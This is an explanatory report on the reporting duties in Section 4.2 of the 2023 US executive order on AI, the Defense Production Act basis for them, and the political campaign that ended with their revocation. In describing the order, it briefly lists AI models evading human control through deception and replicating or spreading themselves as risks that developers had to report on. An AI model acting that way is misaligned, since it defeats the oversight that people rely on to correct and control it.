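# The campaign against compute-threshold reporting under the 2023 US executive order on AI

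## What did the 2023 executive order require AI developers to report?

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI) on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. The 36-page order covered civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI. One short part, Section 4.2, required companies to report to the government on the most powerful AI models they were building and on the large computing clusters that could train such models. Whether a developer had to report depended mostly on how many elementary arithmetic steps, or operations, it used to train a model. The order set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

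Think tanks, trade groups, Republican lawmakers and state attorneys general opposed these reporting requirements until the order was revoked. Several of their objections depend on the exact wording of Section 4.2 and of the 1950 statute it relied on.

### The duties in Section 4.2

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of certain AI models and from holders of large computing clusters (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023).

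The model-reporting duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts instead of relying on human labels. The model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and work across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading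 human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer released it with technical safeguards against the dangerous uses.

A company in this position had to report to the government "on an ongoing basis" about any current or planned work on training such a model, and about the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them and how the company guarded them. The weights are the numbers a model has learned by the end of training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

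The remaining item was red-teaming, structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its flaws. Companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and what they had done to meet safety objectives. NIST had 270 days to write that guidance, so the order included an interim clause. Until the guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on four subjects:

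- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could find software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that the model could replicate or spread itself.

The interim clause reached tests that a company had already chosen to run. It did not oblige anyone to run one.

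The duty to report computing clusters applied more widely, covering any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster, whether or not it trained its own models. It required less information, namely each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

In Section 4.2, Biden also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud-computing providers to report foreign persons who used their machines to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. This part rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the department pursued it through a separate draft rule.

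### The thresholds

Whether a model counts as a dual-use foundation model depends on what it can do, which its developer may not know until training is over. Section 4.2 based the reporting trigger on quantities that a developer can estimate in advance. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined those conditions, the order's own figures applied.

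The general reporting threshold for models was training that used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Integer operations work on whole numbers and floating-point operations on a computer's approximation of real numbers, but the order counted them alike. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also covered computing clusters that were housed in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

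A cluster running at exactly the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations. A real training run on such a cluster would take longer, since no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum. Separately, people disputed what 10^26 operations meant for the models of the day and whether compute was a sensible proxy for danger.

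### The Defense Production Act

Biden based the reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for the national defense. Congress let four of the act's seven original titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, and Titles I, III and VII survive. The expired titles included powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real-estate credit.

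Title I lets the president allocate scarce materials and require businesses to accept federal contracts and perform them ahead of their other work. The government uses it routinely. Baker's *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) put the Defense Department's use at about 300,000 contracts a year. Title III covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies that expand the supply of critical goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Biden administration used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to pay for factories that made tests and medical gloves. Title VII contains the definitions and various other powers, including voluntary agreements with industry, the screening of foreign investment and, in Section 705, the power to demand information.

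Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, is worded broadly. The president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require people to keep records and file reports, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony, as necessary or appropriate to administer the act. A 2003 amendment made explicit that this power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The same penalties apply to anyone who willfully discloses information that a company submitted in confidence, unless the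 president has determined that keeping it secret would harm the national defense.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency best known for export controls, uses Section 705 to survey industries. Its questionnaires cover topics such as employment, research, suppliers, customers and finances. Baker lists past subjects including rare earth elements, the C-17 transport aircraft and underwater acoustics. BIS had last published an assessment of the American AI sector in 1994. More than two years before Biden's order, Baker suggested that the government could use Section 705 to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs. Baker expected "challenge and controversy" if the government used it on commercial AI companies outside the traditional defense industry.

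The law firm Covington noted in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the order cited the Defense Production Act without naming a specific provision, and that Section 705 looked the most relevant. The Bureau of Industry and Security later cited Section 705 expressly, but whether that section could support the reporting requirements remained in dispute.

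Most of the DPA is temporary law. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, but let it lapse in October and November 2025. With the next expiry set for 30 September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in its August text of a stopgap spending bill. The stopgap became law in early September and funds federal agencies until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The power to demand information continues for two years after the act itself ends.

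### From a survey to a proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, within the 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) summarises Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's remarks on the plan at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford University. On 29 January, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the administration had used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report information, "especially AI safety test results".

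Companies told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they held, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). Their answers stayed confidential.

The order called for ongoing information, which a single survey could not provide. On 9 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. BIS called the January survey a "pilot survey" in its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The full proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, with a month for public comment. BIS presented the reports as a continuing assessment of an industry that defense manufacturers would depend on. It wanted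 to know whether those manufacturers would have enough capable models, whether the models were reliable and secure, and what adversaries might do with them.

The process would have run in two stages, a short notice and then a questionnaire. Notices would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, each covering activities planned for the following six months. For example, a company that decided in March to start a training run above 10^26 operations in August would have to email BIS about it by 15 April. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit. If BIS only wanted clarification, the company would have seven days and could ask for more time. Afterwards, a company with no further runs or clusters to report would still have to confirm this every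 quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it could stop until it had something new to report. Companies that had completed the January survey would only have to report changes.

BIS's proposed rule filled in several points that the order had left open. It defined "training" to include later fine-tuning as well as the initial run, and "company" to include universities and non-profit research centers. It counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. It kept the 10^26 threshold but left biological models to a separate survey. The order had listed training activities, model weights and red-team results. The proposed rule added a fourth heading for other information on safety, reliability or national security risks, and allowed BIS to ask about matters beyond all four.

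The definition of a reportable cluster changed more than the definition of a reportable model.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Machines together in a single data center | No such condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Theoretical maximum for AI training | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |

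Without the single-site condition, machines in several buildings could count as one cluster if a fast enough network joined them. But the higher network speed would exclude some slower clusters that the order had covered. BIS specified "without sparsity" so that holders would not measure capacity by the higher peak speed that chipmakers often advertise, which assumes a chip can skip over zeros in the data.

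BIS never issued a final version of the rule, so the proposed quarterly reporting system had not taken effect when Trump revoked the order. The January survey was the only round of reporting that the Commerce Department had put in place by then across the companies it had identified.

### What the duties left out

Section 4.2 required companies to report, but it did not require a license. A company could begin a training run above the threshold without permission and release the finished model before officials had read or approved its test results. The section did not empower the Commerce Department to delay a model, demand changes to it or take it off the market, even if the red-team results were alarming. The proposed rule gave it no such power either, though BIS could respond to a worrying report with more questions. A company's legal risk lay in willfully failing to report, which Section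 705 makes a crime. Section 4.2 did not require companies to publish anything, and BIS committed to treating every submission under the proposed rule as confidential.

### Light-touch policy

Even a duty confined to reporting conflicted with the light-touch approach that many of its opponents shared. Advocates of that approach hold that new technology should be allowed by default and that government should mostly intervene after someone has shown harm. They cite American internet policy in the 1990s as a precedent. In 1996 Congress enacted Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for most of what their users post. The following year the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. Where government had to step in, the framework called for minimal, predictable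 and simple law. Entrepreneurs could launch most online services without a regulator's permission, and light-touch advocates give that freedom much of the credit for the American internet industry's success. On this view, a federal duty to report a model before it has harmed anyone, and in some cases before it exists, comes too early.

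## Who campaigned against the reporting duties, and how did the order come to be revoked?

Advocates of light-touch policy began arguing against Biden's order within hours of its signing and continued for almost fifteen months, through press statements, records requests, letters and congressional hearings. Their campaign did not stop the Commerce Department from collecting reports from AI companies or planning to collect more. The duties ended because Trump, who had promised to cancel the order, won the 2024 election. Most of the campaign took place after he made that promise.

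### First reactions, October and November 2023

Most technology groups praised the order on the day it was signed, Axios (2023) reported. Linda Moore, president of the trade group TechNet, predicted that it would strengthen American leadership in AI. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was confident that the company's existing practices would fit the order's principles. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, another trade group, made the sharpest industry objection, calling the order a "back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy" in NetChoice's *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. Amazon, Google and Meta belonged to NetChoice and also to groups that had welcomed the order, so NetChoice's statements are weak evidence of what its largest members wanted.

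Policy analysts had only a press summary to work from that day, because the White House had not yet released the order itself. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in a post that he took this as a bad sign for transparency. Americans for Prosperity (2024), an advocacy group in the political network of the industrialist Charles Koch, later reproduced the post. The summary described the reporting duty as covering any foundation model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Someone who had read only the summary could not have known that the duty would apply just to very large training runs.

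Adam Thierer quoted this description in *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, published the same day by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Thierer became one of the campaign's most cited voices. He objected that the order stretched the Defense Production Act, but wrote far more about its other provisions. His "greater concern" was that Biden had encouraged the FTC to police AI markets. He also feared that agencies would gradually turn NIST's voluntary guidance into binding rules. He welcomed the plan to make it easier for skilled immigrants to get visas, and did not object to agencies using NIST's guidance for themselves.

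Other groups soon repeated the point about the Defense Production Act. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance credited it to Thierer in a statement. In *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023), James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity accused the White House of emulating Europe's technology policy.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed an open letter to President Biden on 2 November 2023 with other investors, AI researchers and academics. According to Chilson's *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories saw the order as a threat to open-source software, which they valued as a competitive counterbalance to proprietary platforms. The next day, *The Biden Executive Order on AI* (2023), published on the law-and-economics blog Truth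 on the Market, also criticised the order as anticompetitive and warned that a market's imperfections do not by themselves justify intervention.

The campaign's first formal step came on 14 November 2023, when the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the charitable arm of the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, filed Freedom of Information Act requests. It sought records on why the administration had invoked what the foundation called emergency powers. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023), its analyst Thomas Kimbrell argued that any regulation of AI was a job for Congress. The foundation objected in particular that the duties seemed to reach developers with no government contract. The requests were part of an existing, wider project against presidents' use of emergency powers.

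Kimbrell and Czerniawski's late 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, compared the AI order with Biden's use of the Defense Production Act during the 2022 baby formula shortage. The act was due to expire in 2025, and they wrote that Congress should either tighten its definitions and strengthen oversight or consider letting it lapse. This was the most drastic of the critics' proposals, since the military also relies on the act for routine contracts.

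Republicans with power over technology legislation had by now taken the same side. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained in mid-November of "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens" on developers, according to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce chair critiques Biden's AI executive order*. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, praised the order's "consensus goals and guardrails". That month the legal scholar Aram Gavoor warned, in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, that such an ambitious order could politicise a subject on which the two parties in Congress had been fairly close. Gavoor also thought it might reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

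### December 2023

On 2 December 2023 Trump, then running for the Republican nomination, told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. He tied the promise to free speech and also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. He made the promise without mentioning the Defense Production Act.

Four days later, a House Oversight subcommittee held its first hearing on the order. Its chair, Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina, took a fairly neutral tone. *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023), from the committee's press office, reports that she stressed the need to recruit AI experts into government and industry.

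One witness that day, an economist named Hammond from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, supported the provisions that other free-market groups were attacking. In *White House Policy on AI*, Hammond (2023) accepted that using the Defense Production Act "may be controversial" but thought it warranted where models posed genuine risks to national security. Hammond argued that the compute threshold singled out the few companies trying to build human-level AI and left nearly all other research alone. The testimony called Section 4.2 a "light-touch approach", in contrast to the European Union's AI Act, but asked Congress to watch for mission creep in the related duty on cloud-computing providers.

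McMorris Rodgers questioned administration officials a week later, on 13 December, at a full hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The majority's staff had titled the hearing "Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation", according to the committee's *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In opening remarks quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*, she said she feared that parts of the order "started down the path of the European Union", whose negotiators had agreed on the AI Act the week before.

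In a short exchange on Section 4.2, McMorris Rodgers argued that its scope was very broad and that it moved the country towards a "permission based approval process", Axios reported. She also thought Biden was inconsistent for using the Defense Production Act here but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor plants. Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, answered that the department did not see it as an approval process and that "it's really just an information gathering exercise". Khan was right about the text of the order, which did not require a company to get anyone's consent to train or release a model. But his answer did not address McMorris Rodgers's worry about where such reporting might lead.

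Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican in a bipartisan group working on AI legislation, told reporters that colleagues were also concerned about the use of the act. He did not question Biden's intentions but said "we'd like to do this with legislation".

### The lawsuit and the attorneys general's letter

By 1 January 2024, The Washington Times (2024) was reporting that AI makers had begun to grumble about the order. On 26 January, the day BIS sent its survey to AI developers, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued for records it had requested in November. The Commerce Department and NIST had not responded to the request, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024). The suit did not ask a court to strike down the reporting duties.

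Politico reported on the same day that lobbyists, lawmakers and activists were working against the order's use of the Defense Production Act. The groups were open about their ties. In its account of the effort, Americans for Prosperity quoted Thierer at R Street and referred to its "friends at the Abundance Institute", a new non-profit that promotes emerging technology, where Chilson became head of AI policy. It also quoted Brian Chau of the Alliance for the Future, who blamed calls for AI regulation on well-funded extremists and on billionaires frightened by science fiction.

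State officials joined the campaign on 2 February 2024, when Utah's attorney general, Sean Reyes, and 19 other Republican attorneys general wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to object to the order. Most of the signatories came from the South and the Great Plains, according to the Utah Attorney General. They argued that the Defense Production Act lets a president order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a technology.

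They also alleged a political motive. In the letter, which Fox News obtained first, they called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was building AI models and pressing those companies to change the models to suit the administration. They offered no example of such pressure in the passages that Fox News quoted, and the first survey had gone out only a week earlier. They also accused the administration of creating a "governmental black box" by not disclosing how it would use the information. This complaint had more support, because the administration had published very little about the survey.

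The attorneys general had sent their letter as a comment on a NIST request for information, as the State AG Report noted. NIST had asked about its own assignments under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the order, so much of the letter concerned a section on which NIST had not invited views. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, took a different approach in its comment on the same request, *240202 Comments RFI Artificial Intelligence NIST* (2024). Filed the same day, it thanked NIST and praised the agency's existing framework for managing AI risks.

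None of the twenty states later challenged the order in court. The letter mainly gave critics in Washington a legal opinion from elected law officers to cite, and Mace and Thierer both cited it the following month.

### The hearing of 21 March 2024

Mace's subcommittee returned to the order on 21 March 2024 in a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". The Republican majority called three critics: Thierer, Chilson and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Democrats called Nicol Turner Lee, director of the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution. The full transcript is in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024).

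Mace's tone had hardened since December. She called the use of the Defense Production Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", and asked what AI reporting had to do with defense production. She warned that foreign spies might steal the reports, recalling that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. She told the panel that companies had to share their most valuable secrets "on a daily basis", but the order required "ongoing" reports without setting a daily schedule. She also asked whether companies should have to hand over all their test results, even those on politics or religion, though the order required only the results of relevant red-teaming.

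Thierer thought the order turned a law meant to encourage production into one that would restrain it. In the written testimony *White House Overreach on AI*, Huddleston (2024) saw a shift from the light-touch approach towards one in which innovators ask permission first, and feared that presidents would keep the new power once they had it. Huddleston also told the committee that developers of high-risk AI would have to submit to "government-run" red-teaming. But under Section 4.2, companies were to report the results of tests based on NIST's guidance, and the section gave the government no role in running them.

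Chilson attacked the order's size. It was 88 times longer than the median executive order, by Chilson's count, and contained 136 separate deliverables. The only longer executive orders in American history were two that set out the military's manual for courts-martial. Most of the deliverables did not concern Section 4.2. Chilson also predicted that companies might keep their models below the compute threshold to avoid reporting, or move abroad.

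Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether anyone had used the Defense Production Act to extract information from companies before. Thierer was not aware of any case. Chilson had heard of a recent request under the AI order but knew of no earlier one. In written testimony for the same hearing, however, Chilson had described Section 705 as most commonly used for "industrial base assessments", surveys that companies must answer. The spoken answers left the committee with the impression that the government had never before used the act to demand information, though BIS had done so for decades in other industries.

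The Democrats mostly defended the order as a whole. Gerry Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, reminded Republicans that witnesses they had picked for the December hearing had praised it. He rejected the charge that Biden had usurped Congress, telling Chilson that members had introduced 28 bills on AI and passed none, and that "this is not a serious Congress". Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts spoke about biased algorithms and facial recognition, and Stephen Lynch, also of Massachusetts, spoke about faked recordings in elections, but the reporting duties did little about these problems.

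That left Turner Lee to defend the use of the Defense Production Act almost alone. When Mace asked whether the Commerce Department could keep the reports safe from foreign adversaries, only Turner Lee answered yes. She stressed that the act applied to a small part of the order and argued that the president had used it because Congress had not legislated. She conceded that the government needed to clarify how it would enforce the duties. Asked about Pressley's concerns, she agreed that protecting people from bias did not require the Defense Production Act.

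Mace asked at the hearing whether the Commerce Department was doing anything to carry out the provisions based on the Defense Production Act. Chilson knew only of a reported request to some companies in mid-December, and did not see why it had been sent when no existing model was understood to have met the threshold. The White House had announced almost two months before the hearing that it had compelled developers to report. Neither the chair nor the campaign's best-informed witness could describe the survey, which supports the critics' complaint about transparency but also suggests that Congress had not tried very hard to learn about it.

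Republicans also differed somewhat among themselves. William Timmons of South Carolina opposed the order but conceded that Congress needed to "get our act together". Eric Burlison of Missouri thought the states might do better with a range of experiments. Thierer was wary of that and wanted Congress to override state and local AI laws. He cited New York City's rules on AI in hiring as a warning about a patchwork of such laws.

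The hearing clearly recorded the parties' positions but produced no legislation. The Washington Times (2024) described the committee as divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power. Six days later, Axios (2024) reported that the administration was approaching the order's 150-day milestones and that federal AI regulation was advancing mostly through the executive branch.

### What the critics accepted

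Hardly any of the leading critics wanted the whole order revoked. Mace was "glad" that it strengthened the government's AI workforce and made it easier for agencies to contract with AI companies. Chilson thought Biden had the strongest legal and policy case for directing agencies to assess and manage their own use of AI, and called some of the actions the order authorised advisable. Thierer told the committee that some provisions other than those he criticised were "more reasonable".

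According to these views, Congress or a new president could have removed Section 4.2 and a few other contested passages while leaving most of the order in place. Politicians who took up the cause did not distinguish those passages from the rest of the order.

### From Raimondo's questioning to the election

In late June 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, put the legal question to Raimondo at a hearing on the Commerce Department's budget. He noted that the country was not at war and argued that the companies in question had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied that the relevant industries were no longer just "tanks and missiles", and listed AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones. Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo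 on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) that the administration was not trying to increase AI production and that there was no shortage to remedy.

Raimondo had explained why AI might matter to defense, but not why a law about industrial production allowed the department to ask for safety tests. BIS addressed this more fully that September in a proposed rule that tied the reports to the needs of defense manufacturers. Raimondo also asked Congress to give BIS more tools, which the foundation took as a sign that the department lacked the authority it claimed.

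In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. The platform did not mention the Defense Production Act, the compute threshold or the reporting duties. Its objection to the order's politics was closer to the attorneys general's letter and Trump's rally speech than to the legal case Chilson and Huddleston had made in March.

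On 16 July, the day after the Republican convention adopted the platform, Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, announced their support for Trump on a podcast. Their reasons included AI policy, cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. Some investors who had earlier written to Biden were now backing his opponent. Horowitz later announced a donation to Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, but the firm's policy positions did not change. Other technology investors supported Harris throughout.

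BIS published its proposal for quarterly reporting in September, after ten months of objections. Trump won the election on 5 November. In December he chose the investor David Sacks to lead White House policy on AI and cryptocurrency, and named Sriram Krishnan, who had recently left Andreessen Horowitz, where he was a partner, as a senior adviser on AI.

### The orders of 20 and 23 January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 in an order called *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order was one line in the list. At the top, Trump gave general reasons about diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, but none about AI.

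Trump gave his reasons three days later in a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He directed Sacks and other officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, agencies that could not do so at once were to grant all available exemptions until they could.

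The election was the decisive cause of the revocation. Despite the campaign, by November 2024 Congress had passed no law against the reporting duties, no court had ruled on them, and BIS was preparing to expand them. If Harris had won, BIS would probably have finished its rule. Trump promised to revoke the order in December 2023, before the lawsuit, the attorneys general's letter and the March hearing. By then, critics had published statements, the investors had written their letter, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation had requested records.

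The campaign had some effect. Trump revoked the 2023 order but at first kept another that Biden had signed on 14 January 2025 to speed up energy permits and open federal land for AI data centers. Republicans saw some of their own goals in the January order even as Trump promised to scrap Biden's AI policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025). Trump replaced it with his own in July 2025. His different treatment of the two orders matched a distinction that critics had drawn since October 2023, between helping AI companies build and making them answer to the government. The critics had also helped turn the fairly technical 2023 order into a party issue, much as Gavoor had feared. It is harder to tell how much this influenced Trump himself. In the rally speech and the platform, the complaint about innovation appeared alongside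 one about censorship and left-wing ideas, which might well have been enough for a candidate to promise repeal.

### What lapsed and what stayed

The revocation ended the reporting duties in Section 4.2 and removed the order that the proposed rule was meant to implement. BIS had closed the comment period on 11 October 2024, which left it little more than three months to finish the rule before Trump took office.

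Neither of Trump's orders mentioned the answers companies had given in the January 2024 survey, or told the department to return or destroy them. Section 705's confidentiality rules still protected them. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the government also kept its general power to survey industries. In the month of the revocation, *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, still set out how a president could lawfully apply the act to AI.

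Some of the work the critics had accepted survived in altered form. Trump's second order gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. In April 2025 the office issued replacements that kept the chief AI officers agencies had appointed under Biden. Companies could still use NIST's published guidance voluntarily.

The 10^26-operation threshold also outlived the order by a few months, in a rule with a different legal basis. On 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most of it limited how many advanced AI chips each country could buy. It also placed the first export controls on model weights. A company that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations would need a license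 to send the weights to many foreign destinations. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, as well as models less capable than the best of those.

The rule restricted companies more than a duty to report did. It did not depend on Executive Order 14110, so Trump's revocation of the order did not affect it. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Chipmakers led the opposition, chiefly over the limits on hardware sales, and several allied governments resented being placed in the second tier of buyers. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, citing the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with the countries the rule had downgraded.

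## Did the Defense Production Act authorize the reporting duties?

A president can bind private companies by executive order only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives him the power to do so. Biden addressed most of the 2023 order to federal agencies, which a president may already direct, but in Section 4.2 he told the Commerce Department to impose duties on companies. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients from November 2023, pointed out that these duties had to be authorized by a statute. It left open whether the Defense Production Act (DPA) was enough, though critics of the order were certain that it was not.

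No court settled whether the Defense Production Act authorized the reporting duties before Trump revoked the order, so the answer has to come from the act's wording, the government's past use of it and the arguments on each side.

### What the act says

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to demand from "any person" information and reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the act. A "person" can be an individual, a company, an association or a state government, and need not have a federal contract. In 2003, Congress added a sentence covering "industry studies" of how well the country's industrial base can support the national defense.

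The reporting duties therefore had to help the government administer the DPA, and a study of the AI industry's ability to support the national defense would count. Whether the duties qualified on that basis depends largely on what "national defense" means. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* first lists "programs for military and energy production or construction". It also covers homeland security, stockpiling, space, certain aid to foreign countries "and any directly related activity". A second sentence adds emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Critical infrastructure can be physical or "cyber-based" if its loss would debilitate national security, which here includes the economy and public health.

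The act's definition of "national defense" was much narrower in 1950, when it covered military and atomic-energy operations, according to Mehra, whose January 2025 brief is one of the fullest legal arguments against Section 4.2. Congress added space in 1970, energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Nicastro (2024), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told a House committee that these additions had expanded the purposes for which a president may use the act.

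In 2009 Congress also changed the act's term "domestic defense industrial base" to "domestic industrial base". The term now covers domestic businesses that supply, or could reasonably be expected to supply, what the national defense requires "during peacetime, national emergency, or war". This arguably could include an AI developer that had never sold anything to the Pentagon.

### The case against

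Chilson raised three objections in written testimony for the House hearing of March 2024. The first was that the DPA exists to increase defense production in emergencies. Section 4.2 neither gave priority to government contracts nor paid for new capacity. It required sensitive documents from companies that might have no government contract. Chilson expected it to produce little beyond "reams of filings" and a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own.

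Chilson also argued that the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, so a president could not make the decision for Congress with a general reference to the DPA. By one think tank's count, Congress had 78 active bills on AI before it.

Finally, Chilson argued that the DPA is an emergency power and that there was no emergency, because AI had been advancing for decades, the transformer design behind ChatGPT dated from 2017, and the United States led the field. Chilson accepted that Biden had mentioned risks to national security, but argued that the DPA addresses only the risk that American industry cannot supply what defense and disaster recovery require, and that AI was not in short supply.

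The twenty Republican attorneys general relied on the difference between encouraging the production of AI and regulating it. In their letter, as Fox News quoted it, they accused Biden of giving the Commerce Department a "gatekeeping function" over AI development.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* questioned whether AI had much to do with defense. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes, saw a clearer link in missile parts, ventilators "or even infant formula". It doubted that the most advanced models could help anyone build biological weapons or hack into systems. As evidence, it cited a $5 million prize, then unclaimed, for a model that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

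Mehra's argument is harder to answer because it starts from Section 705 itself. Mehra conceded that the section's broad language would give a president considerable discretion to demand reports from AI developers. But that discretion covers only what is necessary or appropriate for administering the act, whose purpose is to ensure that critical goods and services are available for the national defense. A president who gathers information for another purpose, however worthwhile, is not administering the act.

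Mehra supported this reading with a history of the DPA. Gerald Ford used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Ronald Reagan to develop fiber optics and microelectronics for weapons, and Trump to obtain ventilators during the pandemic. In each case the country needed something tangible. Mehra criticized two uses where that need was missing, Trump's order that meat-processing plants stay open and Biden's effort to speed up the production of baby formula. With AI, Mehra argued, Biden was seeking "abstract knowledge" about a technology that companies were already producing in abundance.

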